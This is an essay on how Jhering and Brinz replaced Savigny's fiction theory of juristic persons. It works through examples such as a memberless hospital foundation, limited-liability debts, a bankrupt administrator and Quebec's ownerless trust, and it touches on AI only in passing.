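# Jhering's and Brinz's alternatives to the fiction theory of legal persons, and what they imply for AI

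## The fiction theory and the problem it left

In law, a person is whatever can hold rights and owe duties. Human beings are persons, and so are companies, universities, cities, charities and states. A company, for example, can own a factory, borrow money and sue a customer. Lawyers use the term "juristic person" for anything other than an individual human being that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The nature of juristic persons was one of the great debates of nineteenth-century German private law. So many jurists joined in that Martin Wolff, lecturing in Oxford in 1938, joked that legal authors could be divided into those who had written on the subject and those who had not yet done so. Fleischer (2023) repeats the joke in a history of the debate in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*. Newer candidates for legal personhood include animals, nature and AI, which Kurki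 discusses as emerging categories in *Legal Personhood*.

For much of the nineteenth century, the usual account of juristic persons was the fiction theory, which held that only human beings are naturally right-holders and that juristic persons are artificial right-holders that the law creates. Rudolf von Jhering and Alois Brinz both rejected the artificial person but disagreed about what remains without it.

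A simple case shows what they were arguing about. Suppose that a hundred years ago a widow left a building and a sum of money for the care of the sick poor of her town. The hospital still runs, but the widow is dead, and there are no members or shareholders. The managers look after the building, but they may not sell it and keep the money, and they take nothing with them when they retire. The patients use the beds but cannot sell them or leave them to their heirs, and next year the patients will be different people. Yet the building is not free for anyone to take. A stranger who moved in would be trespassing, and a roofer who mended the roof could sue for the bill. Who owns the building? A lawyer will correctly answer that the hospital foundation owns it, but this mostly shifts the question to what the foundation is, since it is not any person we could point to.

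A foundation is a harder case than an ordinary company because it is an endowment with a purpose but no members. A corporation is an association with members, such as a club, a town or a company with its shareholders. German jurists counted both as juristic persons, and the German Civil Code gave each its own group of sections, but its drafters wrote that explaining what a juristic person is was a task for scholarship. English-speaking lawyers can miss the distinction because the common law gives charities the corporate form too, as Freund pointed out in *The Legal Nature of Corporations* (1897). Calling a charity a corporation suggests a body of people, even when the important thing is a fund and its purpose.

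A corporation has members, though they do not own its property. Freund lists the consequences: a corporation can contract with one of its own members and sue that member, a member cannot settle a private debt with a claim that belongs to the corporation, and title to the property does not change when members join or leave. Still, anyone who suspects that the company's factory "really" belongs to some human beings can name the members. The hospital has no members. In Swiss law, as the Rechtswissenschaftliches Institut of the University of Zurich teaches it, neither the founder nor the beneficiaries are owners or members of a foundation, though the beneficiaries may have claims under its statutes or under legislation.

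German courts faced this difficulty in the 1820s, when they had to decide whether the heir under Johann Friedrich Städel's will was the city of Frankfurt or the art institute that the will itself was supposed to create. Jurists also disagreed about whether a charitable foundation was a person at all. According to the treatise *System des gemeinen deutschen Privatrechts*, Roßhirt denied outright that it was, and Mühlenbruch, who wrote a book on the Städel case, argued against him.

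### Savigny's argument

Friedrich Carl von Savigny (1779–1861), the head of the historical school of German jurists, gave the answer that later writers argued with. He published it in Berlin in 1840, in the second volume of *System des heutigen Römischen Rechts*, his treatise on Roman law as it applied in his own day.

The fiction itself was much older. Binder (1907), in *Das Problem der juristischen Persönlichkeit*, traces it to the medieval canon lawyers, who faced practical questions about whether a corporation could be excommunicated, swear an oath or stand as godparent. Pope Innocent IV thought not, because a corporation is a legal name without a body and can act only through its members. Later jurists drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They reasoned that if the law can feign a person, it can also feign a soul for that person, so a corporation can commit crimes and be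 punished. Because the fiction can support either answer, it does not explain very much. On Binder's account, Savigny added a reason for the fiction, which he drew from a general view of what rights are and whom they are for.

He began with what a right is. Free beings who live side by side will get in each other's way unless each has a secure space to act in, and law is the rule that draws the invisible boundaries between these spaces. On this view, known as the will theory of rights, a right is one such space, in which its holder's will has power. If a farmer owns a field, the farmer, rather than the neighbour, decides what happens inside the hedge.

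Savigny wrote that all law exists for the sake of the moral freedom inherent in each individual human being. The idea owes a good deal to Kant, for whom law was the set of conditions under which one person's free choice can coexist with another's. If rights exist to give a free will room to act, only a being with a free will has a natural claim to them, and Savigny assumed that only individual human beings have one. He concluded that the original concept of a person in law must coincide with the concept of a human being. In his formula, every individual human being, and only the individual human being, has legal capacity.

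Taken strictly, the formula would leave cities and hospitals without legal capacity. Savigny therefore allowed that positive law, the law in force in a given place, can modify the formula. Positive law can deny legal capacity to some human beings, wholly or in part, or extend it to something other than an individual human being. Such an extension creates a juristic person, a subject that lawyers assume purely for legal purposes.

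Savigny limited the extension of legal capacity to property in private law. He reasoned that property by its nature enlarges its holder's power, and a juristic person's power can be enlarged as well as anyone's. Family relations are excluded, so a city can own a forest but cannot marry. He defined the juristic person as an artificially assumed subject capable of holding property. The extension also requires the state's approval. Savigny argued that a human being's body makes the claim to legal capacity visible, while an artificial subject has no such sign unless the highest authority supplies one. If private people could create juristic persons as they pleased, he argued, nobody would know which ones existed, and dishonest people would take advantage.

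Fleischer defends Savigny against critics who accused him of denying that associations exist. On Fleischer's reading, the "fiction" concerned only legal consequences and meant that the rules for persons should be applied to an association for purposes of property. Savigny did not ask what an association was in fact. His models were towns, villages and the state treasury. The joint-stock company, for which Prussia passed a general statute in 1843, does not appear in the *System*.

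The theory works rather well for corporations. Savigny placed their rights in an "ideal whole" and denied that they lie in the members, even taken together. A town therefore remains the same owner after every inhabitant has died and others have taken their place. He also held that an association which needs three members to begin can continue with one.

### Where the argument strains

The theory's weak point is that it defines a right as a space for somebody's will, then artificially extends rights to things that have no will. The hospital foundation makes no decisions itself, and the managers who decide for it do not hold its rights. Savigny's remark that property secures and enlarges free activity explains the widow's property while she lived, but it is hard to see whose free activity the building enlarges now. Gierke (1902), in *Das Wesen der menschlichen Verbände*, made the objection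 more harshly, comparing the fictitious person, which can neither will nor act, to an incurable lunatic who gets through life by means of guardians.

A defender can answer that this is simply what a fiction is. The law pretends that there is a holder and, if a holder needs a will, pretends that there is a will too. This answer is consistent, but a pretence is normally about something real, such as the actor who plays a king, and the answer doesn't identify what that is here. Freund thought it strange that so many followers of the theory called the corporate person false without feeling obliged to describe the truth behind it. He named the English jurists Holland and Markby, who did not attempt an explanation, and John Austin, who said only that feigned persons let lawyers abbreviate and that the rights and duties in truth concern physical persons. Freund saw two possibilities. Either the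 rights of the fictitious person belong to other, real people, or nobody holds them. He suggested that perhaps the first is true of business companies, whose rights would be those of the shareholders, while the rights of charities are "in reality nobody's rights". The second possibility requires an explanation of how a right can exist if nobody holds it.

Bernhard Windscheid, a follower of Savigny, came close to accepting that a right can exist without a holder. The first volume of his textbook on Pandect law, the Roman-based private law of the German lands, appeared in 1862. Windscheid agreed with Savigny that a right is a power of will conferred by the legal order, and that its natural holder is a human being, since only human beings have wills. But he conceded that some existing rights have no human holder. The most obvious way to describe these, he wrote, is that they have no holder at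 all and only a destination, meaning a purpose they serve. He gave a psychological explanation for why lawyers still talk about juristic persons. Human nature is deeply drawn to personality, and people naturally resist the thought of a right without a holder, so they imagine a person to hold it.

This is a surprising thing for a defender of the fiction theory to write. In Savigny's version, public authority creates the artificial person, which serves a legal function. In Windscheid's, the artificial person begins to look like a habit of mind, which is poor evidence about who owns a hospital. If the plain description is that the right has a destination and no holder, it seems odd to prefer an artificial holder because that description feels better. Windscheid also defined a right as a power of will conferred on someone, so a right without a holder should be impossible, yet he reported that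 such rights exist. Binder read the passage as the resignation of a philosophical thinker who could not make reality fit his system. That seems fair, though Windscheid did openly acknowledge where the system failed to fit.

Otto von Gierke (1841–1921), who made the jibe about the lunatic in his 1902 inaugural address as rector of the university in Berlin, proposed a more drastic solution. He denied that only individual human beings are real persons. In that address and in works of 1887 and 1895, he argued that an association is a living unity made up of human beings, with a will of its own, and that it acts through its board or assembly much as a human being acts through hand and mouth. On this view, the law recognises a person that already exists. Gierke granted that the state can give or refuse this recognition, but he thought that doing so arbitrarily would offend against the idea of law.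 Binder objected that Gierke had shown only a resemblance between associations and human beings, when he needed a characteristic that the two share. The theory also gave awkward results. Gierke concluded that a company with one remaining shareholder must cease to be a person, since one individual cannot form a common will. But the German Imperial Court held in 1888 that a mining company survived when one holder acquired all its shares, as Savigny's view would suggest. It is also not obvious, at least at first sight, whose common will could be the living owner in the case of the memberless hospital.

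### What Jhering and Brinz kept

By the early 1870s Savigny's account had enough rivals that the law faculty at Leipzig offered a prize for an assessment of the "new views" on juristic persons. Zitelmann published the winning essay, *Begriff und Wesen der sogenannten juristischen Personen*, in 1873. Jhering and Brinz also rebelled against the fiction theory in this period, but they were more conservative than Gierke on the point he cared about most, because they agreed with Savigny that human beings are the only real persons. Brinz wrote that there is in truth no second species of person beside the human being, and he argued for this in the first edition of his Pandect textbook as well as in later ones (the first volume of the third edition came out in 1884). Binder, who thought this shared premise had caused the whole confusion, complained that opponents of the fiction theory had never dared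 to question it.

Anyone who keeps that premise but gives up the fiction needs another way to account for the hospital's building. Freund described two possibilities, which are more or less the ones Jhering and Brinz took. Jhering returned to Savigny's first step and redefined a right as a legally protected interest. On that definition, the holder need not be the one whose will governs the building, and we can look for the holder among the human beings whom the building serves. Brinz questioned Savigny's assumption that property must have an owner, and held that it can belong to a purpose instead.

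## Jhering: the human beneficiaries are the real right-holders

Rudolf von Jhering (1818–1892), who taught law at Göttingen, came to companies and hospitals by way of a more general question, which was what a right is. Binder regards his theory of juristic persons as a largely accidental result of the answer. The argument appears in *Geist des römischen Rechts*, Jhering's long study of the spirit of Roman law, and it goes roughly like this:

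1. Infants and the insane have rights, although they have no will capable of exercising them.
2. So the essence of a right is not power for somebody's will. Rights are legally protected interests.
3. The holder of a right is whoever may claim the enjoyment of it.
4. Only human beings enjoy anything.
5. So the true holders of a corporation's rights are its members, and the corporation is only a form in which they appear.

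### Rights without a capable will

In *L'esprit du droit romain*, the French translation of his book, Jhering argued against the will theory by pointing out that every legal system he knew of lets a small child or an incurably insane person own property, with only slight restrictions. He wrote that their rights would be like spectacles in the hands of the blind if rights existed to give a will room to act.

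A will theorist can say that the law protects the will a child will one day have. Jhering thought this might explain why the law protects the child's life, but not why the child can inherit a house before growing up, or why the law protects someone who will never regain a will. He found one philosopher of law, Adolf Helfferich, who accepted the consequence and wrote in 1863 that there is no true right where the will is dormant. Helfferich held that the law protects infants because the legislature can extend personal capacity as it likes. Jhering replied that on this view only a legislator's whim makes it a crime to kill an infant.

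A four-year-old who inherits a house owns it, even though a guardian decides whether to mend the roof and which tenant to accept. If rights followed the will, the guardian would be the owner. The house is the child's because the guardian has to manage it for the child's benefit. Jhering concluded that the right-holder is the person who can claim the profit, whoever makes the decisions. Somebody else can take over the decisions without acquiring the right, but nobody can divert the benefit without damaging the right itself. He called the person for whom the law intends the benefit the *Destinatär*, or beneficiary.

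This is the interest theory of rights. Jhering defined rights as legally protected interests. Each right has two parts: something useful to a person, and the legal protection that surrounds it like the husk of a fruit. His list of interests includes freedom, honour and family ties, and he thought wealth would be worth nothing without them. Binder therefore read him too narrowly when he complained that the theory turned rights from an ethical category into an economic one.

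The theory also affects which promises the law should enforce. Suppose a farmer promises a neighbour never to sell a certain field, and the neighbour gains nothing from the promise. If the point of a right is power over another person's will, the neighbour has acquired a valid right. Jhering pointed out that Roman law generally treated such agreements as void, and he agreed, because otherwise people could bargain away their freedom piece by piece for nobody's benefit.

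Gierke thought that a right-holder needed more than an interest. In a passage that Binder quotes, he held that the law can successfully make persons only out of bearers of free will. This suggests an objection to the formula: a protected interest is not yet a right. Jhering's own examples support the objection. A tariff on imported cloth protects domestic manufacturers, but no manufacturer has a right to have customs officers collect it. A legacy for a niece's dowry also helps her future husband, but he cannot demand it. Jhering therefore required that the right-holder be able to set the protection in motion, normally by suing, so that a right is a self-protecting interest. A guardian can bring the suit if it is in the holder's name and for the holder's benefit.

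This restores part of the will theory that Jhering had rejected, since a power to sue is a power to decide something. Binder accused him of throwing out the baby with the bathwater. The example of an infant shows that somebody else can do the willing for a right-holder, but not that rights involve no willing at all.

The best reply is that Jhering gave the will a different role, that of choosing how to enjoy what one owns. An owner makes this choice by living in a house, letting it, selling it or giving it away. Jhering admitted in a footnote that a child's property is like a body without a soul, because nobody can freely choose what it is for. So a capable will makes ownership fuller, but a person without one is still an owner. That seems right about infants, though it means that Jhering's famous formula is incomplete.

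### Who enjoys a company's property?

Jhering argued that a juristic person has no interests or purposes and cannot enjoy anything, so a right it held could never do what rights exist to do. A corporation's present and future members profit from its property, and he insisted that their benefit is the purpose of the arrangement, not a side effect like manufacturers' gain from a tariff. He warned that anyone who forgets this will start by treating a farm as the holder of the right of way that serves it and end by treating bearer bonds as persons.

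Gierke's followers reject Jhering's premise that a corporation has no life of its own. *Real entity theory without metaphysics* (2025) defends their side against Stephen Bainbridge, who objects that corporations do not themselves act because they need human beings to make and carry out decisions. Even if Bainbridge is wrong, Jhering's premise could still be true. A board may be able to reach a decision that none of its members would have reached alone, and this may show that a group can act. But it would not settle whether anything can go well or badly for the group apart from the people in it. Suppose a university's current members would all prefer to close it and divide the endowment. A realist will say that the university has an interest in surviving. Jhering can say that the interest belongs to future students, which explains the case at least as well.

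The word "human" is harder to defend. The definition of a right as a protected interest doesn't mention human beings, and Jhering supports the restriction mostly with a Roman text that says nature provides all fruits for the sake of humans. In a 1974 essay reprinted in *Jurisprudence-II*, a University of Delhi course reader (Sankaran, Panicker and Koonan, 2020), the philosopher Joel Feinberg starts from much the same idea and reaches a different result. He argues that the beings that can have rights are those that can have interests, and that interests require something like desires, aims or urges. A trustee who looks after money left to a dog is therefore protecting the dog's interests, and the dog is the beneficiary. Feinberg's test still excludes mere things, so it doesn't support the view that a company enjoys its own factory. But it makes the fourth step a claim about which beings have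 interests, and Jhering would have to argue for that claim in the case of dogs or AI systems.

### What the corporate form is for

Jhering thought that even if the members are the true right-holders, the law needs the corporation to make lawsuits practical. Two hundred villagers who share a pasture might owe a merchant for fencing. The villagers know roughly who has what share, but the merchant doesn't, and some villagers have died or sold their shares since the work began. If the merchant had to sue each villager for the correct fraction, a valid claim could fail. An ordinary agent would not solve the problem, because the agent would have to prove authority from each villager, and that authority can end when a villager dies or withdraws it.

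The law solves this by treating the group's dealings with outsiders separately from the relations among its members. To outsiders, the group is a single artificial right-holder that can sue and be sued. Jhering called this holder a mask and a mouthpiece for the people whose interests are at stake. For small groups, the Romans could more simply make each partner creditor or debtor for the whole amount, but this was impossible for a town or for one of the large companies that collected taxes for the state. Within the group, members keep their own rights, such as the right to sue for a dividend or to challenge an irregular decision by the majority.

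Jhering's theory led him to reject some jurists' view that when a private association dissolved, its property went to the state treasury unless the members had validly decided otherwise. These jurists reasoned that the person who owned the property had ceased to exist. Jhering called their view absurd and compared it to saying that a thing becomes ownerless when it falls to pieces.

Binder's main objection is that this account of the mask assumes what it should explain, namely how something else can hold rights "outwardly" if only human beings can hold them. Jhering had written that the true right-holder stands behind the pseudo-holder, and Binder replied that behind the realistic theory stands the fiction of a personality that does not exist. Binder thought the trouble began earlier, when Jhering went from asking what a right is to asking who holds one, without asking what it means to be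 a right-holder. Jhering had found two elements in a right, enjoying and disposing (which Bekker would later assign to an enjoyer and a disposer), but he never worked out how they are related.

Jhering has a decent answer to the first half of this. He describes the facts behind the mask and explains why people find it useful, which is more than most followers of the fiction theory did. A fiction explained this way is not very mysterious.

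The second half is more damaging, because Jhering himself says that a right needs both an interest and the ability to protect it by suing. When a customer owes the company money, the members have the interest, but the power to sue belongs to the company. Jhering would presumably say that the company sues for its members as a guardian sues for a child. But a guardian sues in the child's name, whereas the company sues in its own, and a member who sued the customer would lose. If the members can't protect their interest by suing, it is not clear why they count as the holders of the right. So Binder seems correct that Jhering should have explained what a right-holder is.

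### The bracket theory and three members

English-language textbooks call Jhering's view the "bracket" or "symbolist" theory, but his own images in these passages are the mask and the mouthpiece. The name "bracket" was in print by 1900, when Gierke's English translator introduced "what we may call the Bracket Theory or Expansible Symbol Theory" and placed Jhering in the same line of thought. The phrase "what we may call" suggests that the name was new. R. W. M. Dias's textbook, which Sankaran and colleagues excerpt, uses "'Symbolist' or 'Bracket' Theory". "Symbolist" looks like a shortening of "expansible symbol", though it is unclear who shortened it.

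The picture comes from algebra, where we can treat (a + b + c) as one quantity while we calculate and open the bracket when we want to see what is inside. In the same way, "the company" would be a convenient sign for its members. We can test this by replacing "the company" with its members in a sentence and checking whether the meaning stays the same.

Suppose a company has three members, who hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the shares. They have paid for their shares in full and have limited liability, so they are not liable for the company's debts. The company has assets of 100,000 and owes a supplier 150,000. If "the company" were simply short for the members, "the company owes 150,000" should mean that the members owe 75,000, 45,000 and 30,000, but they owe the supplier nothing. Nor do they owe 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000, the sums we get by dividing up the assets instead. The company still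 owes the full 150,000, although the supplier will probably never recover the last 50,000.

The sentence about the company is true and the sentences about the members are false, so they cannot mean the same thing. The same difficulty arises in Roman law. Binder quotes the Roman rule that a debt to a corporation is not a debt to its individual members, and the same Roman text adds that the members do not owe what the corporation owes.

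Jhering did not quite make the mistake himself. He wrote that the community appears outwardly as the right-holder, rather than the members in proportion to their shares. But he also wrote that the expression "juristic person" serves only to designate the interested people without otherwise identifying them, which rather encourages the translation.

H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, thought that the traditional theories all went wrong by asking what the word "corporation" stands for, because nothing in the world simply corresponds to legal words of this kind. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, quotes his 1953 inaugural lecture, which describes one of these theories as the view that a company's name is "just a collective name or abbreviation" for complicated but plain facts about ordinary people. The rival theories said that it names a fictitious person or a real one.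 Hart proposed taking a whole sentence instead, such as one saying that a company owes a supplier money, and describing the conditions under which it is true. These include a contract that somebody with authority signed for the company, and rules about what property the supplier can collect the debt from.

A reductionist could try a longer translation. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, whose view also appears in Sankaran and colleagues' extract from Dias, held that only human beings have claims and duties, but that special rules limit how far each is responsible, for example to the amount of their shares. The corporate person is then a procedural device that lets a court settle the immediate dispute and leave the detailed accounts between individuals for later. This translation accounts for limited liability, but it has to mention the property held in the company's name and the rules about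 using that name. The name is therefore no longer an abbreviation for the members, and the translation is close to the description that Hart recommended.

Jhering's claim about who benefits survives. If business recovers and the assets grow to 190,000, the company will have 40,000 left after paying the supplier, and members who then wound it up would receive 20,000, 12,000 and 8,000. Limited liability also benefits the members, because without it the missing 50,000 would have cost them a further 25,000, 15,000 and 10,000, if they had shared the loss in proportion. We can use Hart's method to work out when the company owes money, but not for whose sake companies exist, which was the question Jhering cared about.

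Even so, "the members benefit" is only roughly true. While the company cannot pay its debts, the remaining 100,000 is useful mainly to the supplier. This probably fits the view of Susan Watson, the other critic whom *real entity theory without metaphysics* answers, who suggests that the defining feature of the company has been its fund rather than the association of its members. Jhering can reply that the supplier has a separate right to payment, and that a human being still ultimately benefits.

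### When there are no members

A foundation has no members who could be the real right-holders. Jhering admitted that this case was more complicated, but he again treated the human beneficiaries as the right-holders, whether they were the poor, the sick, widows, orphans or lovers of art. In his view, treating a foundation as a person is only a way of devoting property to the interests of people whom nobody has yet identified.

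Sankaran and colleagues include a case from 2000 in which the Supreme Court of India had to decide whether the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, could own land in the village of Bilaspur. The court held that it was a juristic person. In an earlier inquiry, one family had said that the villagers gave the land to its ancestors to feed and shelter travellers, while other villagers said that their forefathers had given it in the name of the scripture. Jhering would have looked for the travellers and worshippers who benefited from the land, and would not have needed to ask what a book can enjoy.

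Dias objects that Jhering's theory does not explain foundations for mankind generally or for animals. A foundation for mankind is perhaps less of a problem than a home for stray dogs, since mankind at least consists of human beings. Jhering counted giving as a way of enjoying one's property, so he could say that the founder of the home enjoys the dogs' comfort, but that explanation fails once the founder dies.

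The most serious difficulty comes from a distinction that Jhering himself drew. If a foundation's terms identify exactly who should benefit, that person can sue and so has a right. But if a board chooses the beneficiaries, nobody can sue for a place, and the choice is a matter of administration. The widow's hospital is probably the second sort. A sick and poor inhabitant of the town has an interest in a bed but cannot demand one, and so on Jhering's definition has no right to it, let alone to the building. Some of next year's patients may not even have been born. Yet the hospital can remove a trespasser, so somebody or something seems to have a right.

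Jhering noticed a version of the problem. He asked what happens if the managers of an art institution close its doors or admit only artists, and he pointed to a law of the emperor Justinian that allowed any citizen to sue to have a charitable bequest carried out. He argued that there is a right here because the citizen has an interest and can protect it, even though the citizen also pursues the general interest. But "any citizen" includes a rich and healthy one who will never need the hospital, and who can sue without being one of the people the widow left her money to help. In a country without Justinian's rule, there may be no such lawsuit. It is therefore much easier to identify the hospital's purpose than a human being who owns it.

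## Brinz: property that belongs to a purpose

Alois Brinz (1820–1887), a Bavarian professor of Roman law, thought the hospital has no owner. Hölder's *Natürliche und juristische Personen* (1905) dates the theory to 1857.

Brinz replaced the distinction between two kinds of person, human and juristic, with a distinction between two kinds of property. Some property belongs to someone, as a field belongs to a farmer, and some belongs to a purpose, such as the care of the sick poor in the widow's town. The second kind is purpose-property (*Zweckvermögen*), and it is what people are actually referring to when they speak of "the foundation". Brinz attributed the habit of imagining a person in such cases to a psychological drive that also operates outside law, much as Windscheid did for rights with only a destination.

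Brinz held that purpose-property is legally protected even though no human being owns it. In this it differs from ordinary ownerless things, such as a shell on the beach, which belong to whoever takes them first.

Hölder describes Brinz's theory as giving a purpose the same relation to its property that a person has to theirs. The two relations can't be quite the same, because a farmer can plough a field, sell it or let it go to weeds, and a purpose can't do anything. When a building belongs to a purpose, ownership consists only of rules about how people may treat the building, such as rules that keep strangers out. These rules seem to be enough for a building, since we can state them all without mentioning an owner.

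Hölder points out that the theory was designed more for foundations than for corporations, while Gierke's theory of living associations has the opposite bias. The widow fixed the hospital's purpose before she died, and her managers have to accept it. A club's purpose depends on its members. If twenty bowlers agree to take up chess instead, the club's money will pay for chessboards, so it seems odd to say that the money belonged to bowling. Hölder complained that under the German Civil Code even the members of a charitable association could change its purpose and use its property for their own benefit if they all agreed. He thought this rule rested on a mistake about what such associations are. But if the members can change the purpose, the purpose is hardly a substitute for an owner.

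Brinz could say that a business company's property belongs to the purpose of enriching its members. This is true enough, but it is a less direct version of Jhering's theory. Purpose-property can still account for the company whose three members owed its supplier nothing. The supplier can claim only the 100,000 in the fund, as we would expect if the debt is tied to the fund and not to the members.

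### The bankrupt administrator

Suppose a single administrator manages the hospital's endowment of 1,000,000. The administrator is personally bankrupt, with private debts of 400,000 and nothing to pay them with. A supplier has an unpaid bill of 50,000 for beds delivered to the hospital. A donor has promised the hospital 20,000, in proper legal form, but has not yet paid.

Under Brinz's theory, the administrator's private creditors get nothing from the endowment, because creditors can seize only what their debtor owns and the administrator does not own it. The administrator ordered the beds for the hospital, so paying the supplier uses the fund for its purpose. The supplier receives the full 50,000, which leaves 950,000 in the fund.

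This needs a theory because a legal system can protect the fund without giving the supplier a direct claim on it. Smith (2008), in *Trust and Patrimony*, explains how this happens in the English trust, where a trustee owns property but must use it for others or for a charitable purpose. The trustee's private creditors cannot claim the trust property. But a roofer or supplier who deals with the trustee cannot claim it directly either, and has to sue the trustee personally. Normally this does no harm, because the trustee can pay the bill from the trust, or pay it privately and be reimbursed from the trust.

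If the administrator were an English trustee, the right to take 50,000 from the trust would be one of the administrator's own assets and would pass into the bankruptcy. On one reading of the cases that Smith discusses, all the creditors would then share the 50,000. Their claims total 450,000, so the supplier would get about 5,556 and the private creditors about 44,444. Most writers think the supplier should come first and receive the whole 50,000. Even then, the supplier's claim can't be better than the trustee's. If the administrator had earlier cost the trust 30,000 through some unrelated misconduct, the right to reimbursement would shrink to 20,000, and the supplier would bear the loss.

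Making the fund liable for its own debts avoids all of this. The fund could still have an owner, because the figures are the same if a juristic person owns the endowment and owes the supplier. The bankruptcy shows that the hospital's property must be separate from the administrator's, and Brinz offers one explanation of the separation.

### A claim without a claimant

The donor's 20,000 is harder to explain. The fund does not have the money yet, only a claim to it. A claim is normally a relation between someone who must pay and someone who may demand payment. Here the donor must pay, but it is unclear who may demand payment.

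The 20,000 can't be owed to the administrator in a private capacity, since the bankrupt administrator's creditors could then take it. Nor can it be owed to the widow, who is dead. The donor promised nothing to any particular patient, and no patient could sue for the money. Brinz can't say, as most lawyers would, that it is owed to the foundation, because he denies that there is any such person. That leaves the purpose, the care of the sick, and it is hard to see how anybody can owe money to a purpose.

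Binder thought the theory failed here. He granted that we can just about imagine a thing tied to a purpose although nobody has any right in it. A building still exists without its owner, but if we take away the creditor from a debt, nothing seems to be left to tie to the purpose. Older jurists had classed claims as "incorporeal things", but Binder didn't think this helped, because it only turns a relation into a thing, as the fiction theory turns a fund into a person.

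The objection also applies to more than claims. Binder suggested in passing that a person's property strictly consists of rights over things, not the things themselves. If so, the endowment contains ownership of the building, not the building itself, and ownership seems to need an owner just as a claim needs a creditor. The supplier's bill raises the same difficulty, since a debt needs a debtor. Hölder held that nobody can have a duty without the ability to act, and a purpose cannot act.

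In a sentence that Binder quotes, Brinz conceded that property belonging to no person cannot be made up of rights that by definition belong only to persons. He replied that lawmakers could have given purpose-property its own kinds of rights, different from those of human owners, and he thought that German law had partly done so. Roman law had instead treated the fund's rights and transactions as if the fund belonged to a person. The administrator who sues the donor therefore exercises a subjectless right, which neither the administrator nor anyone else holds and which exists only for the sake of the purpose.

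Binder replied that Brinz's answer hides the problem. He had asked how anyone can conceive of a right without a holder, but Brinz had described how one legal system managed in practice. Binder took this answer as an indirect admission that Brinz could not solve the problem from his starting point.

Brinz's "as if" largely brings back the fiction he wanted to get rid of. On Fleischer's reading, Savigny himself meant little more by the fiction than this kind of "as if". The pretence also affects who has to pay what. Suppose the administrator privately owes the donor 20,000. The donor can't deduct that from what the donor owes the hospital, because the two debts are not between the same parties. But if the donor also supplied the beds, the donor's debt to the hospital will normally be deducted from the price of the beds, and the donor will receive 30,000 from the fund. Both results depend on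 treating the fund as a single party that can owe and be owed.

Still, Brinz can use the rules for persons without believing in the person, if he can restate them without mentioning it. The donor must pay 20,000 into the fund. The administrator may sue for it, but may not keep it or forgive the debt as a favour. The donor may deduct what the hospital owes the donor, but not what the administrator personally owes. Given these rules, it is hard to think of a practical question about the 20,000 that we could answer only by naming a creditor. If there is no such question, a right without a holder is unusual but possible.

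Brinz's mistake was to accept that rights, by definition, belong to persons. On that premise, a right without a subject is a contradiction, and Roman practice can't remove it. If he had rejected the premise, he could have answered Binder directly, though he would then have had to explain what a right is, as Jhering tried to do. Hölder would have worried less, because he thought that some legal fictions were unavoidable. His example was an agent who makes a contract with himself on behalf of a client. Only one person takes part, so it isn't really a contract, but the law can give it the effects of one. By that standard Brinz's "as if" is acceptable, but it leaves him much closer to Savigny than he meant to be.

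### Bekker's disposer and enjoyer

Ernst Immanuel Bekker, another German scholar of Roman law, tried to say more exactly what a right-holder does. He had first wanted to explain securities, and was willing to treat the paper itself as the right-holder, the sort of conclusion Jhering warned against. Bekker revised his theory after Jhering published his own.

Like Jhering, Bekker began from infants, whose rights a guardian has to exercise. Binder reports that Bekker first tried to save the role of the will by counting the guardian's will as the child's, but saw that this made the child an abnormal case. So he distinguished the disposer, who exercises the right, for instance by letting a house or suing the tenant, from the enjoyer, whom the right serves. A capable adult who lives in her own house is both. When a child inherits a house, the guardian is the disposer and the child is the enjoyer.

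Jhering had removed the will from the definition of a right, but Bekker kept it and assigned it to the disposer. He also saw no reason why an enjoyer had to be human. If the disposer is the right-holder, then only human beings can hold rights, and not even all of them. An AI that administered a fund would make the assumption that only humans can be disposers somewhat harder to maintain. If the enjoyer is the right-holder, no will is required, and Bekker thought that things and even incorporeal relations could then hold rights as well as people. He was willing to let a testator provide for a pug, a hunting horse, a stable or a park, whereas Jhering had to find a human being who benefited from the provision for the pug.

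Bekker agreed with Brinz that juristic persons are mostly purpose-property in the hands of an administrator. But Brinz left the owner's place empty, while Bekker put an enjoyer behind the administrator. He regarded "juristic person" as a form of thought by which we compare a complicated arrangement with the simplest one, in which one human being both decides what to do with the property and enjoys it. The hospital works more or less as if a single adult owned and used the building, although the administrator decides and the patients get the beds.

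This is a good description of the donor's promise. The administrator can demand the 20,000, and the sick will benefit from it. Bekker couldn't settle which of the two is the right-holder, and he despaired of an answer that would satisfy everyone. He admitted that the idea of an enjoyer stayed rather vague. In his later textbook he dropped it from the definition and said that, for property rights at least, the holder is the one to whose property the right belongs. According to Binder, this meant the person for whose debts the property is liable. Binder objected that the definition is circular. Under it, the endowment belongs to whoever owes the supplier 50,000, but we can't tell who owes the money without already knowing whose endowment it is.

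Binder nevertheless thought that Bekker had come close, and that Bekker's error was to keep looking for the right-holder after splitting the role in two. This seems correct, because if we know who may sue the donor and for whose sake, it isn't clear what more we would learn from knowing which of them "really" holds the claim.

### The ownerless trust in Quebec

Brinz had said that a legal system could design purpose-property from scratch, and Quebec has gone a long way towards doing so. The idea reached Quebec through Pierre Lepaulle, a French jurist who used the German *Zweckvermögen* to explain the English trust to lawyers on the Continent. In a 1931 treatise, he looked for the essential elements of a trust by ruling out whatever he thought a trust could do without. A trust does not need a settlor (the person who sets it up), because some trusts arise by operation of law. A charitable trust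 has a purpose but no beneficiary. Courts replace a missing trustee, so he concluded that a trustee is not essential either. He was left with a patrimony, which is a set of assets and the debts payable from them, and its dedication to a purpose.

Smith argues that Lepaulle got the English trust wrong. Courts find a new trustee precisely because the trust consists of the duties that some trustee owes. Lepaulle's theory still shaped a Mexican statute of 1932 and later the Civil Code of Québec.

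Québec's code closely resembles Brinz's theory. Under article 1260, a settlor transfers property to a separate patrimony dedicated to a particular purpose, and a trustee undertakes to hold and administer it. Under article 1261, this patrimony is autonomous, and neither the settlor, the trustee nor the beneficiary has any "real right" in it, meaning a right in the property itself, such as ownership. The trustee has exclusive control, and the title documents are in the trustee's name, but the trustee counts as an administrator of other people's property, even though no other person owns it.

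In Quebec, the bankrupt administrator's private creditors would get nothing from the endowment. The law firm Lavery confirms that a trust patrimony is not liable for the debts of the settlor, trustee or beneficiary, with exceptions such as fraud on creditors. An administrator who orders beds in the name of the trust patrimony is not personally liable to the supplier if the order is within the powers of the office. The administrator can also sue the donor. The code allows some private trusts to have no beneficiary, such as one to preserve a building. A public official, the Public Curator, may then exercise "the rights granted to the beneficiary", which is a clear case of rights without a subject.

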